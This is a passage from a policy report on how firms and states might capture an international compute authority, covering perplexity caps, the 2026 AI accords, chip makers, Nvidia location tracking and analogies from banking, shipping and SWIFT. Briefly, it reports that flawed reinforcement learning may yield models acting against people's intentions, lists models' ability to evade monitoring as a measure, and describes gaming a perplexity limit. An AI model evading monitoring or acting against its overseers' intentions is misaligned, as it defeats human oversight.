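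Loss is also easy to game, because a company could change its training to raise a model's loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that learns never to use the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

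Kaplan's last objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has some evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. This admission is more credible because it is awkward for the company.

The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, and Kaplan would keep perplexity alongside measures of finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. There is some evidence on how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capabilities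 improved about half as fast as at the frontier of open-weight models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

### Who could settle the dispute

OpenAI measured perplexity on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Larsen and colleagues point out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't name anyone to decide whether a company has crossed a limit. They still support the idea, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

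A third party could run the same secret text through every company's pretrained model, much as the Basel Committee asked 32 banks to assess the same borrowers. It would have to correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a page into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.2. The second model's loss per token is higher, but its total loss on the page is 240, against 250 for the first, so it predicts the page better.

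Government testing institutes or a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, could probably manage this. They would also need to inspect training methods and data to catch cheating, but the companies currently control access to these. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This goes further than publishing a graph. But evaluators may hesitate to anger a company that can send them away.

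Even a perfect measurement would not determine where the limit should be. OpenAI and Anthropic may each prefer, sincerely or not, a measure that restricts its rivals more than itself. A compute authority could check for this by calculating which companies' existing models each proposed limit would have stopped, as Kaplan did for GPT-4.5 and o3. If it adopted one company's measure of danger without checking, it would risk cognitive capture even before it made any decisions.

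### Is Amodei's plan an attempt at capture?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for the leading AI labs, including his own, along with evaluators inside them and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

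Stigler would have been suspicious too. In a hypothetical example where the assessments and tests cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while a newcomer with $200 million would spend 10 percent. The government would also need help designing the tests, and the established labs have the most relevant experience. The power to block a training run would be especially valuable to any company that could influence when the government used it.

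However, the plan applies to frontier labs, so the newcomer would face these costs only if it trained a model near the frontier. The waiting period would hurt the leader most, because its competitors could catch up in the meantime, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. The government could also block Anthropic's own training.

Anthropic's actions can't yet count as capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because there is no law and so no shift in policy to judge. Sacks would also have to show that the plan would harm the public. Profit alone does not show that, since DuPont could expect to gain from limits on CFCs that also protected the ozone layer. Research on American drug regulation also found that people often allege capture when they dislike a rule.

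The charge still identifies a real danger, which depends on details that legislators would have to write, such as where a threshold falls. One set just below Anthropic's nearest small rival could cripple that rival, and raising it slightly would avoid the harm. Companies could also capture the process by keeping rules weak, which is what most worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. Weak rules would be easier to keep if a legislature rejected every proposal a company supported.

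### Who sets the terms of the 2026 accords

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The companies will also be paying their own auditors, as shipowners pay many of the inspectors who check their ships.

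The White House set the deadlines, but companies may supply much of the content. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that Altman has already linked perplexity to the accord's promise of shared standards. OpenAI may gain the kind of head start that large banks had in the Basel II talks. This time, however, the proposal is public, and critics responded within days.

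More companies than countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9. The signatories were ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries, including France and Canada. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

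Google and Meta were therefore willing to make promises to the American government but not to this group. They may have objected to the text, but a government that can regulate a company at home also has more ways to make it cooperate. The absence of the United States and China matters more, because most of the leading developers are based there. Either country can keep an international body weak by staying out of it. This isn't great-power capture, because no international body yet has a mandate for them to subvert.

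On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for AI risks backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so no one company or country can fill the panel with its own people. The rules don't exclude company employees, which makes them more like the ozone panels' rules than the tobacco treaty's. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can assess published research on AI's risks, but it can't make a company hand over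 a model for testing.

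## Chip makers and cloud operators: firms a compute authority could not do without

A compute authority would need companies' help every week, because its decisions would take effect only through chips that private firms design, make and operate. These firms would be its implementers, meaning firms whose cooperation a body needs to carry out its decisions. The UN's scientific panel on AI, by contrast, can write its reports without much help from companies.

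### From design to data center

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, but it owns no chip factories. It writes its chips' firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, mainly for their own data centers, and Huawei designs them for the Chinese market.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips for all the American designers in the table below, and it earned about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all of the fast memory that sits next to the processor. The finished hardware goes to data centers, whose operators use it or rent it out.

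| Stage | Main firms | Where a compute authority would need them |
|---|---|---|
| Design and firmware | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (United States); Huawei (China) | Writing the chip specification, deciding which hardware to cover |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); SMIC (China) | Verification, because the factory knows how many chips it made |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Verification, because orders for machines reveal new factories |
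| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | Verification, because memory sales are a check on chip counts |
| Data centers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (United States) | Judging danger, passing on the weekly permission, letting inspectors in |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that the five data center companies in the table owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google, the largest owner, has around 25 percent of all compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips Google designed itself. The other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia chips.

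Most of the leading AI developers rent their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A compute authority that wanted to know how a chip was being used might therefore have to ask both its owner and the company renting it.

The five big owners could not achieve a global pause alone. Vitalik Buterin's target was a cut of 90 to 99 percent, but if these owners switched off everything they had, 29 percent of the compute would still be running. Chip design is more concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from only five designers, and Nvidia's chips alone provide most of the compute. A specification that all five designers adopted would cover nearly all new AI hardware. But one of them is Huawei, which has no reason to trust a scheme that its American competitors designed.

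### How the firms could use their position

The designers would have the most influence over the specification. A rule that chips must stop when permission lapses leaves many questions to engineers. Suppose the designers ask for a grace period of 60 days, so that a broken network connection doesn't ruin a customer's work. An emergency stop would then take two months, but an official with no experience of running a data center might well agree because the request sounds reasonable.

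Such an official would also have trouble finding out what is technically possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed an American bill on tracking chips, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who worked on the technical details, said Nvidia's own representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review.

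Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Both statements could be honest, because a trade group speaks for many companies and some may find tracking harder than Nvidia does. Still, Congress debated for months whether the technology existed while the company most able to answer said nothing in public.

The firms also know more than anyone else about where the chips are. Epoch AI's figures are estimates drawn mainly from industry analysts, company statements and financial disclosures, and they don't fully break down the many smaller owners. Cloud operators know who rents their machines and how heavily each customer uses them, but not always for what purpose. Even Nvidia's knowledge has gaps. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips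 into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

Delay may be the easiest form of influence to defend, because designing a chip takes years and some of the delay would be unavoidable. It would also be expensive. Buterin's scheme covers only newly produced hardware, so chips already in data centers would keep running without permission. Suppose the world's compute doubles every year, nobody retires old chips, and every new chip needs permission from a certain date. The share of compute that the authority could stop after t years is

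share = 1 − 2^(−t)

This gives 50 percent after one year, 87.5 percent after three, and 90 percent, the bottom of Buterin's range, after about three years and four months. If the designers won a one-year postponement, the authority would reach 90 percent a year later, and in the meantime the world would install as much uncontrolled compute as it already had. Companies replace old chips, which would shorten the wait, but a postponement would still greatly help anyone who wanted the authority to be weak.

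### Nvidia and the kill switch

Nvidia has already faced pressure from two governments with opposite worries about control of its chips. In May 2025, American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed to meet American limits on exports to China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's statement that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and "remotely shut down the technology".

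Nvidia replied within days, in English and Chinese, with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have them. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

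The security argument is good, since hostile intelligence services would want control of a switch that could stop most of the world's AI hardware. But Nvidia was objecting mainly to controls that are secret or have a single point of failure, whereas Buterin's would be public and need three separate signatures. Nvidia also hoped to keep selling to Chinese customers, so it would have had a commercial reason to reject kill switches even if they were perfectly secure.

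The same statement accepted optional software that customers control, and Nvidia introduced such software in December 2025. The software, later called Fleet Intelligence, shows customers where their chips are but can't turn them off, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that the software's official purpose was to help large cloud companies manage their hardware.

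On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said its location verification tool would become compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that buy AI chips to rent them out. It gave no start date. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026) reports that the tool's records will feed audits by the Commerce Department, and that Bloomberg described the policy as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia sells each year. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that such checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

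Nvidia announced this change the day before Huang faced questions in Congress about smuggling and about his relationship with a former executive of a customer under investigation. The company was probably responding to pressure rather than to a new view of chip security, so its promise could weaken when the pressure eases.

Nvidia has also gained power over its customers. Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026), which relays a report in The Information, says that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each needs. Nvidia can take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. So a private company already decides who gets scarce compute, partly using information that no international body has.

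### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require much less than compute authorization. As drafted, it would allow chip locations to be checked through inspections, companies' own statements, or signals that chips send when they come online. A company's statement is far weaker evidence than a signal, so the strength of these checks would depend largely on what the Commerce Department accepted. A 2025 draft in the House Rules Committee's files also suggested that the industry could benefit in return, since better security could allow larger and faster exports.

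The chip security bill cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Legis1 counted 31 lobbying firms registered on the bill. Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that in July China denounced the bill, along with two other chip bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defense bill, as a threat to global supply chains.

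On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the defense bill. His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed the defense bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of one advocacy group estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

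Foster wants to go further, and told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring a license to operate advanced AI chips. A system would verify the license before a chip could connect. This would be compute authorization run by one government. China's reaction to the H20 suggests that it would object to such a chip.

### What a home government can force

The American government can use existing law to make an AI company stop offering a product. According to an October 2026 article in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic did not restore them until July 1.

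American rules also reach companies abroad. In 2020 the Commerce Department barred foreign factories that use American technology from making chips for Huawei without a license. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, then its second-largest customer. In November 2026 the department began requiring overseas data centers to get a license to supply more than a set amount of computing power to firms based in China. Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that Nvidia said it would apply the new remote access rules worldwide and asked Congress to write them into law.

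Nvidia also has influence in Washington. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House support, to remove an earlier export measure from the defense bill. The senator behind that measure says the company spent $5 million fighting it. When Huang briefly lost his job in November 2026, President Trump called him twice, and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. A government this close to a firm might be slow to enforce an international body's decision against that firm. And if the authority withheld its signatures while the US government wanted American machines to keep running, Nvidia would have to choose which to obey.

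### SWIFT and the Iranian banks

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, has faced a choice like this. It carries payment messages between more than 11,000 financial institutions, and a bank without access has great trouble sending money abroad.

In early 2012 a US Senate committee approved a bill that threatened SWIFT with sanctions if it kept serving blacklisted Iranian banks. In March the European Union prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on the EU sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them two days later. The UN Security Council had sanctioned Iran over its nuclear program but had never ordered the disconnection.

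SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit the program. In 2018 the United States abandoned that agreement, which the Security Council had endorsed and the EU still supported. The EU forbade European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions. But in November, on the day the main sanctions returned, SWIFT announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks. It cited the stability of the global financial system and didn't mention the American threats.

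SWIFT therefore obeyed its home authorities in 2012 and the United States in 2018. Its stated reason leaves some doubt about its motives, but the timing is hard to explain unless it was responding to American pressure. The United States could have punished SWIFT's directors and the banks they worked for, all of which needed dollars. The EU could not threaten anything comparable. Access to American technology could matter as much to a chip maker as access to dollars does to a bank.

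### Ship inspectors and their customers

Many of the inspectors who check ships against IMO's rules work for classification societies, private organizations that also certify that ships are sound. The shipowner chooses the society and pays it.

In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. The Italian classification society RINA had recently renewed the ship's certificate. A French court convicted RINA in 2008, finding that it had acted carelessly and under commercial pressure, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

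One shipwreck doesn't show how often this happens. Societies also have reasons to be strict, since insurers and cargo owners avoid ships with worthless certificates. The largest societies have agreed not to let owners escape overdue repairs by switching between them, and port authorities publish how often they detain ships certified by each society. When Western governments tightened sanctions on Iran in 2012, leading societies stopped certifying Iranian ships, even though they lost customers by doing so. Societies are most likely to defer to their customers when no state is checking their work.

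Data centers could end up with a similar system if operators hired the inspectors who counted their chips. A compute authority could reduce the problem by assigning the inspectors itself and paying them from a common fund.

### Verisign and the internet's root directory

The root zone is the internet's master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .fr. ICANN, a non-profit organization in California, decides what goes in it. Verisign, an American company, edits the list and distributes it to the operators of the servers that answer queries about it. Until 2016 the US Commerce Department had to approve every change.

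Verisign appears to have followed ICANN's instructions on the root zone faithfully. The work is mostly clerical, and Verisign has little to gain from changing an entry. Anyone can also download the zone file and check it against ICANN's decisions. The arrangement hasn't been severely tested since 2016, though. When Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains in 2022, ICANN refused, so Verisign had nothing to carry out.

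Verisign behaved differently when it stood to make money. It also runs .com, and in September 2003 it began sending people who mistyped a .com address to its own search page. ICANN told it to stop, and it did so after less than three weeks, when ICANN threatened to enforce its contract. Verisign then sued ICANN. The settlement let Verisign raise its prices and made its control of .com very hard to take away. Verisign has also complied with American court orders to hand over .com addresses belonging to foreign businesses.

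The company has obeyed the international body on the root zone and its home state on court orders, but in 2003 it acted in its own interest until ICANN stopped it. Its record on the root zone is encouraging for Buterin's design, because his weekly signatures would be just as public, but a chip's internal workings are much harder to check than the root zone, which is a text file.

### Are a few firms easier to control?

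The concentration of this industry has so far looked like a danger, but it could also help a regulator. There are few enough important chip designers that a compute authority could put a permanent inspector in the offices of each one, whereas Codex has to deal with food companies all over the world.

The authority could also check reports from different stages of production against one another. In a hypothetical case, a designer declares 800,000 chips, each of which needs eight stacks of memory, for a total of 6.4 million stacks. If memory makers report selling the designer 8 million, the extra 1.6 million would be enough for another 200,000 chips. The designer would have to account to the authority for the extra stacks, some of which might be in a warehouse.

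Pressure on one supplier can also spread quickly to its customers. A sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia complained to Martin that the new American rules were slowing down honest buyers, but said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if that helped it get chips. Nvidia went from calling for optional software to making it compulsory for some customers in about 16 months, without waiting for the Chip Security Act to pass.

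This is strong evidence that these firms can be controlled, but in nearly every example it was the American government that controlled them. A compute authority could rely on American power only while Washington agreed with it, and would need Beijing's help to control Huawei and SMIC. It would also have trouble making its own threats credible. A bank supervisor can close a small bank and let competitors take over its customers, but nobody could close TSMC as a punishment without losing most of the world's supply of advanced chips.

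## What the cases share, where they differ, and what they predict for a compute authority

No existing international body can shut down an industry, so none is a close model for a compute authority. But the record of these bodies is the best available guide to who would try to influence such an authority, and how.

The evidence column below rates the evidence that influence changed the outcome. The evidence that somebody tried is usually stronger.

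| Case | Who had influence | Route and stage | What changed | Evidence | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel II | Large international banks | Private work with the committee on early drafts | Banks could use their own risk models | Fairly strong | The output floor, 13 years later |
| Basel III at home | Large banks and their governments | National rulemaking | Softer drafts and delays | Moderate | Little so far |
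| Accounting board, 2008 | European governments, for their banks | Public threat to rewrite the rule | Banks could avoid reporting losses | Strong | Nothing at the time |
| Codex labels and formula | Food companies | Seats on delegations during drafting | Some softer wording | Weak | Health groups, divided industries |
| Codex ractopamine vote | Meat-exporting states | Majority vote at adoption | Limits passed by two votes | Weak | Importing states |
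| 3GPP | Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm | Proposals and chairs during drafting | Patented methods entered the standard | Strong for influence, weak for harm | Rivals, the 71 percent rule |
| ITU | China and its companies | Early drafts | New IP failed | Weak | Other governments, rival bodies |
| FATF | Rich founding members | Judgment inside ratings | Possibly kinder ratings | Moderate | Published criteria and reports |
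| IMO | United States, Saudi Arabia | Threats and procedure before adoption | Delay and a weaker text | Fairly strong | Little so far |
| OPCW | United States | Threat to withhold dues | Removal of its head | Strong | A tribunal, too late |
| Tobacco treaty | Cigarette companies | Front groups, friendly delegations | Postponed decisions | Mixed | Leaked and court-released files |
| Methyl bromide | American growers, through their government | Exemptions after the limits | Years of extra use | Fairly strong | Shrinking exemptions |
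| European AI standards | Large technology companies | Drafting | Delay, but no international standard | Moderate | The European Commission |
| SWIFT, 2018 | United States | Threat of sanctions at enforcement | Iranian banks lost access | Fairly strong | EU law, which failed |

### Patterns that hold up

Influence is easiest to exert before outsiders have seen a text. Large banks had helped shape Basel II before small banks learned what it would contain, and food companies had a similar head start on labels. Formal consultations may matter less than their size suggests. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 public comments on 40 American policy documents about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran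 and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with information. Their study doesn't cover what companies told officials in meetings.

Relying on outside experts did the most harm where the organizations supplying them all wanted the same thing, as with banks' risk models. At 3GPP and on the ozone panels, engineers from rival companies checked one another. A regulator should therefore worry less about how many of its experts come from industry than about whether any of them would gain by contradicting the others.

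Precise rules can also hide a lot of judgment. FATF's assessors decide which ratings count toward its fixed thresholds, and banks supplied the estimates for Basel II's formula. Anyone who wants a better result can try to influence the inputs without changing the rule.

National loyalties often weaken international standards when countries write them into law, and they also influence the international talks. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) compares regulators' positions on 30 issues from the Basel II and Basel III talks with the public comments of the largest bank in each regulator's country. The regulators' positions came from leaks to the trade journal Risk.net.

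Regulators opposed a proposal 36 times, and each time their largest bank opposed it too. The most important factor was whether the proposal hurt that bank more than its foreign rivals. When it did, regulators opposed it in 28 of 36 cases, compared with 8 of 83 cases when the largest banks everywhere disliked a proposal equally. Smaller banks' views made no difference. Regulators who had once worked for large banks were the most likely to side with them. Eleven of the 30 proposals were diluted.

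Regulators supported their country's largest bank just as much where smaller banks together were more important to the economy, which counts against the explanation that they were acting out of real concern for financial stability.

Open threats are less common. They appeared when the United States saw a major interest at stake, such as natural gas exports at the IMO and probably Iraq at the OPCW. Most of the well-documented threats are American, partly because American officials published some of them.

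### When firms and states want different things

Judging by the Basel figures, a government will fight for a company when a rule would hurt that company more than its foreign competitors. The growers who used methyl bromide fit this pattern well, because their Mexican competitors could keep using the gas.

Firms and states disagree when a firm wants one worldwide rule and its government wants to keep control. After the IMO talks failed in December 2026, the head of the International Chamber of Shipping said that "a global industry needs global rules", according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). He did not want ships to pay more than once for the same emissions under overlapping carbon prices.

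Nvidia could end up in a similar position, because both Washington and Beijing are putting pressure on it over control of its chips. It might prefer one international rule to two incompatible national ones. That would make it an ally of a compute authority against both governments, at least until the authority wanted to refuse it permission.

### How a compute authority would differ

A compute authority would regulate only a handful of chip designers, so each would gain a lot from a favorable rule and could easily afford to lobby for one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is encouraged when an industry has concentrated resources, innovates rapidly and knows more than its regulators, and all three are true of the chip industry. Inspectors could watch each firm closely because there would be so few, but on balance the small number makes capture more likely.

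Larger stakes also make capture more likely, and they would draw lobbying from more than chip companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the interests of schools, lawyers, media companies and many others who might lobby a central regulator. It also says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors. Some groups might want the machines stopped to protect their own jobs, which would partly offset the pressure to keep them running.

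When a body's decisions are close to yes or no, a single firm is less likely to capture it, because there is little room for private favors. But states are more likely to coerce it, since changing that one body's answer would change the result for the whole world.

Military interest increases the danger most, because armies will depend on AI chips in a way they never depended on food labels. Buterin criticizes the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States would gain a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept a limit on its machines. An authority created that way would serve the United States from the start, without having to be captured.

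Public attention should make capture less likely in the weekly signing, which journalists would follow closely. It would protect the chip specification much less, because hardly anyone would read it.

### Designs that copy existing bodies

Many proposals for international AI institutions borrow from the bodies in the table. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites FATF and the ITU as examples of setting standards and helping countries meet them, and FATF and the IMO as examples of monitoring whether governments apply them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining national regulation, an agreement on secure chips, and an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

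Copying a body's functions would also copy its weak points, such as the discretion in FATF's ratings. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that many researchers consider copying any single institution inappropriate, and that several propose combining features of different ones. Combining features would help only if the designers chose each one for how well it had resisted pressure from powerful firms and states.

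*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) objects more broadly that nobody can separate an institution's design from the distribution of power. States control markets and key supplies, while a few companies decide what to build and when to release it. The essay cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none. China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) treats as another body in an already crowded field. With several bodies to choose from, a state could place its compute under the oversight of whichever was most lenient.

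### Predictions for the five jobs

These predictions assume that governments adopt Buterin's design and that both the United States and China take part. They cover the first ten years. The percentages are rough judgments because there are too few cases to calculate them.

| Job | Likely captor | Route | Confidence | What would prove the prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the chip specification | Chip designers | Early drafts with long grace periods | 80% | Chips stop within two weeks of a lapse, although designers asked for longer |
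| Decide which hardware is covered | The maker of a popular chip near the threshold, with its government | National positions, then national law | 75% | Governments' positions don't depend on where their own companies' chips fall |
| Judge the danger | Leading AI developers | Their tests and former staff | 60% | In blind trials, staff give the same evidence equal weight whoever submits it |
| Issue permission when they should refuse | Data center operators and their governments | Warnings about the cost of stopping | 65% | The bodies refuse the first time events meet their own written criteria |
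| Threaten to refuse permission for gain | A state with many uncovered chips | Pressure on one signing body | 50% | No state links its support for signing to an unrelated demand |
| Verify compliance | States with military data centers | Denied access, generous judgments | 85% | Inspectors make surprise visits to military sites in both the United States and China |

The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* notes that people on the left tend to see capture in weak rules, while people on the right tend to see it in strict rules that burden small companies. A compute authority could fail in both ways.

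The bodies are more likely to fail by never refusing permission, because the losses from stopping would be visible and the disaster it prevented would remain hypothetical. Approving every request would not prove capture, though, because there might have been no good reason to refuse. The bodies would need to publish their criteria for refusal before a crisis so that others could tell whether they were captured or had no reason to refuse.

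A country could hurt a rival by getting permission withheld, even though the same signatures run every covered machine, because the scheme leaves out older chips and countries would own different numbers of them. Suppose country A has 60 units of covered compute and 10 of uncovered compute, while country B has 20 of each. A halt would cut A from 70 units to 10 and B from 40 to 20, leaving B with twice as much as A. B could cause the halt by corrupting or coercing just one of the three signing bodies.

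A company might also gain from a halt that began just after it had finished training a model, while its competitors were halfway through training theirs. This temptation is weaker, because the company would need most of its machines to serve customers. An actual refusal for gain seems unlikely, perhaps a 10 percent chance over ten years, because any state behind it would anger almost everyone else, though threatening to refuse would carry less risk.

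Companies hurt by a refusal could accuse the compute authority of being captured, even if the refusal was justified. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this tactic.

### A threshold revision from first draft to enforcement

The second job offers the most familiar opportunities for capture. In this invented example, companies sell nine million AI chips a year. Two million have a performance rating of 1,500, five million a rating of 900, and two million a rating of 400. The authority's rule covers chips rated above 1,000, so its share of new computing power is

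(2 × 1,500) ÷ (2 × 1,500 + 5 × 900 + 2 × 400) = 3,000 ÷ 8,300 = 36%

Data centers have started linking large numbers of the 900-rated chips, so the authority's staff want to lower the threshold to 600, which would raise the share to 90 percent.

Before writing anything, the drafters ask the maker of the 900-rated chip who buys it, because no one else has good records. The company truthfully answers that many hospitals and universities do, but says little about the much larger orders from AI developers. The published draft sets the threshold at 800.

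Safety groups now ask for 600 and chip makers for 1,000. The company's home government sides with it, because the main foreign competitor sells only chips rated 1,500, which the rule already covers. Bank regulators usually defended their largest bank in this situation. Member states settle on 850 and give companies 18 months to adapt.

The rule would still cover the 900-rated chip, but it leaves the testing method to national law. The legislature in the company's home country follows the advice of the company's engineers and chooses a test at normal running speed instead of maximum speed. The chip scores 840, which is below the threshold, so it doesn't need the security hardware. Inspectors later confirm, correctly, that every chip above the threshold has the hardware.

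Officials can say they lowered the threshold from 1,000 to 850, yet the rule still covers 36 percent of new computing power. Every step has a reasonable defense. To show capture, an investigator would need something like an email proving that the company knew its chip's score when it recommended the test.

The authority could prevent most of this by defining the threshold as a share of new computing power instead of a chip rating. The rule would cover the most powerful chips, as measured by the authority's own test, that together supply at least 90 percent of new computing power. This threshold would move as chips improved, so it would be less open to Buterin's complaint that most regulation is "overfitted" to the present. It would depend on honest sales figures, which the authority could check against the memory makers' records.

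### The record of safeguards

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, greater transparency and procedural safeguards against industry influence on AI policy. The cases support some kinds of safeguard much better than others.

Disclosure worked best when somebody could compel it, as American courts did with tobacco companies. Codex attendance lists let researchers count the company employees at meetings but didn't reduce their number.

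Excluding companies helped in the tobacco case, but nobody could write a chip specification without chip designers. The authority could still bar anyone with a financial interest in AI or chips from holding the signing keys.

Fixed criteria, such as the leverage ratio and FATF's published thresholds, have a fairly good record. But somebody has to protect their inputs, as the chip test shows.

Formal guarantees of independence have the weakest record. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall 2017) scored 53 international organizations on whether staff set the agenda, whether members decide by majority, and whether the organization has non-state funding. Each organization got one score for its written rules and another for how it worked in practice, based on a survey of the organizations' heads and on financial accounts. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.35 and not statistically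 significant.

Organizations with more independence in practice performed better in donor governments' evaluations, while independence on paper made no significant difference. FAO and the World Food Programme have similar formal structures, but the World Food Programme ranked eighth of fifty organizations and FAO fifth from the bottom. States may leave well-run organizations alone, so this doesn't prove that independence improves performance, but it does suggest that a well-written charter is not enough.

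Lall found more practical independence in organizations that had strong partners outside national governments, such as businesses and charities, and in those that did technically complex work. Both of these protections against states could expose a compute authority to influence from firms. Complexity helped banks persuade their supervisors, and the most capable business partners would be chip makers. Universities, insurers and companies that merely use AI would be safer allies.

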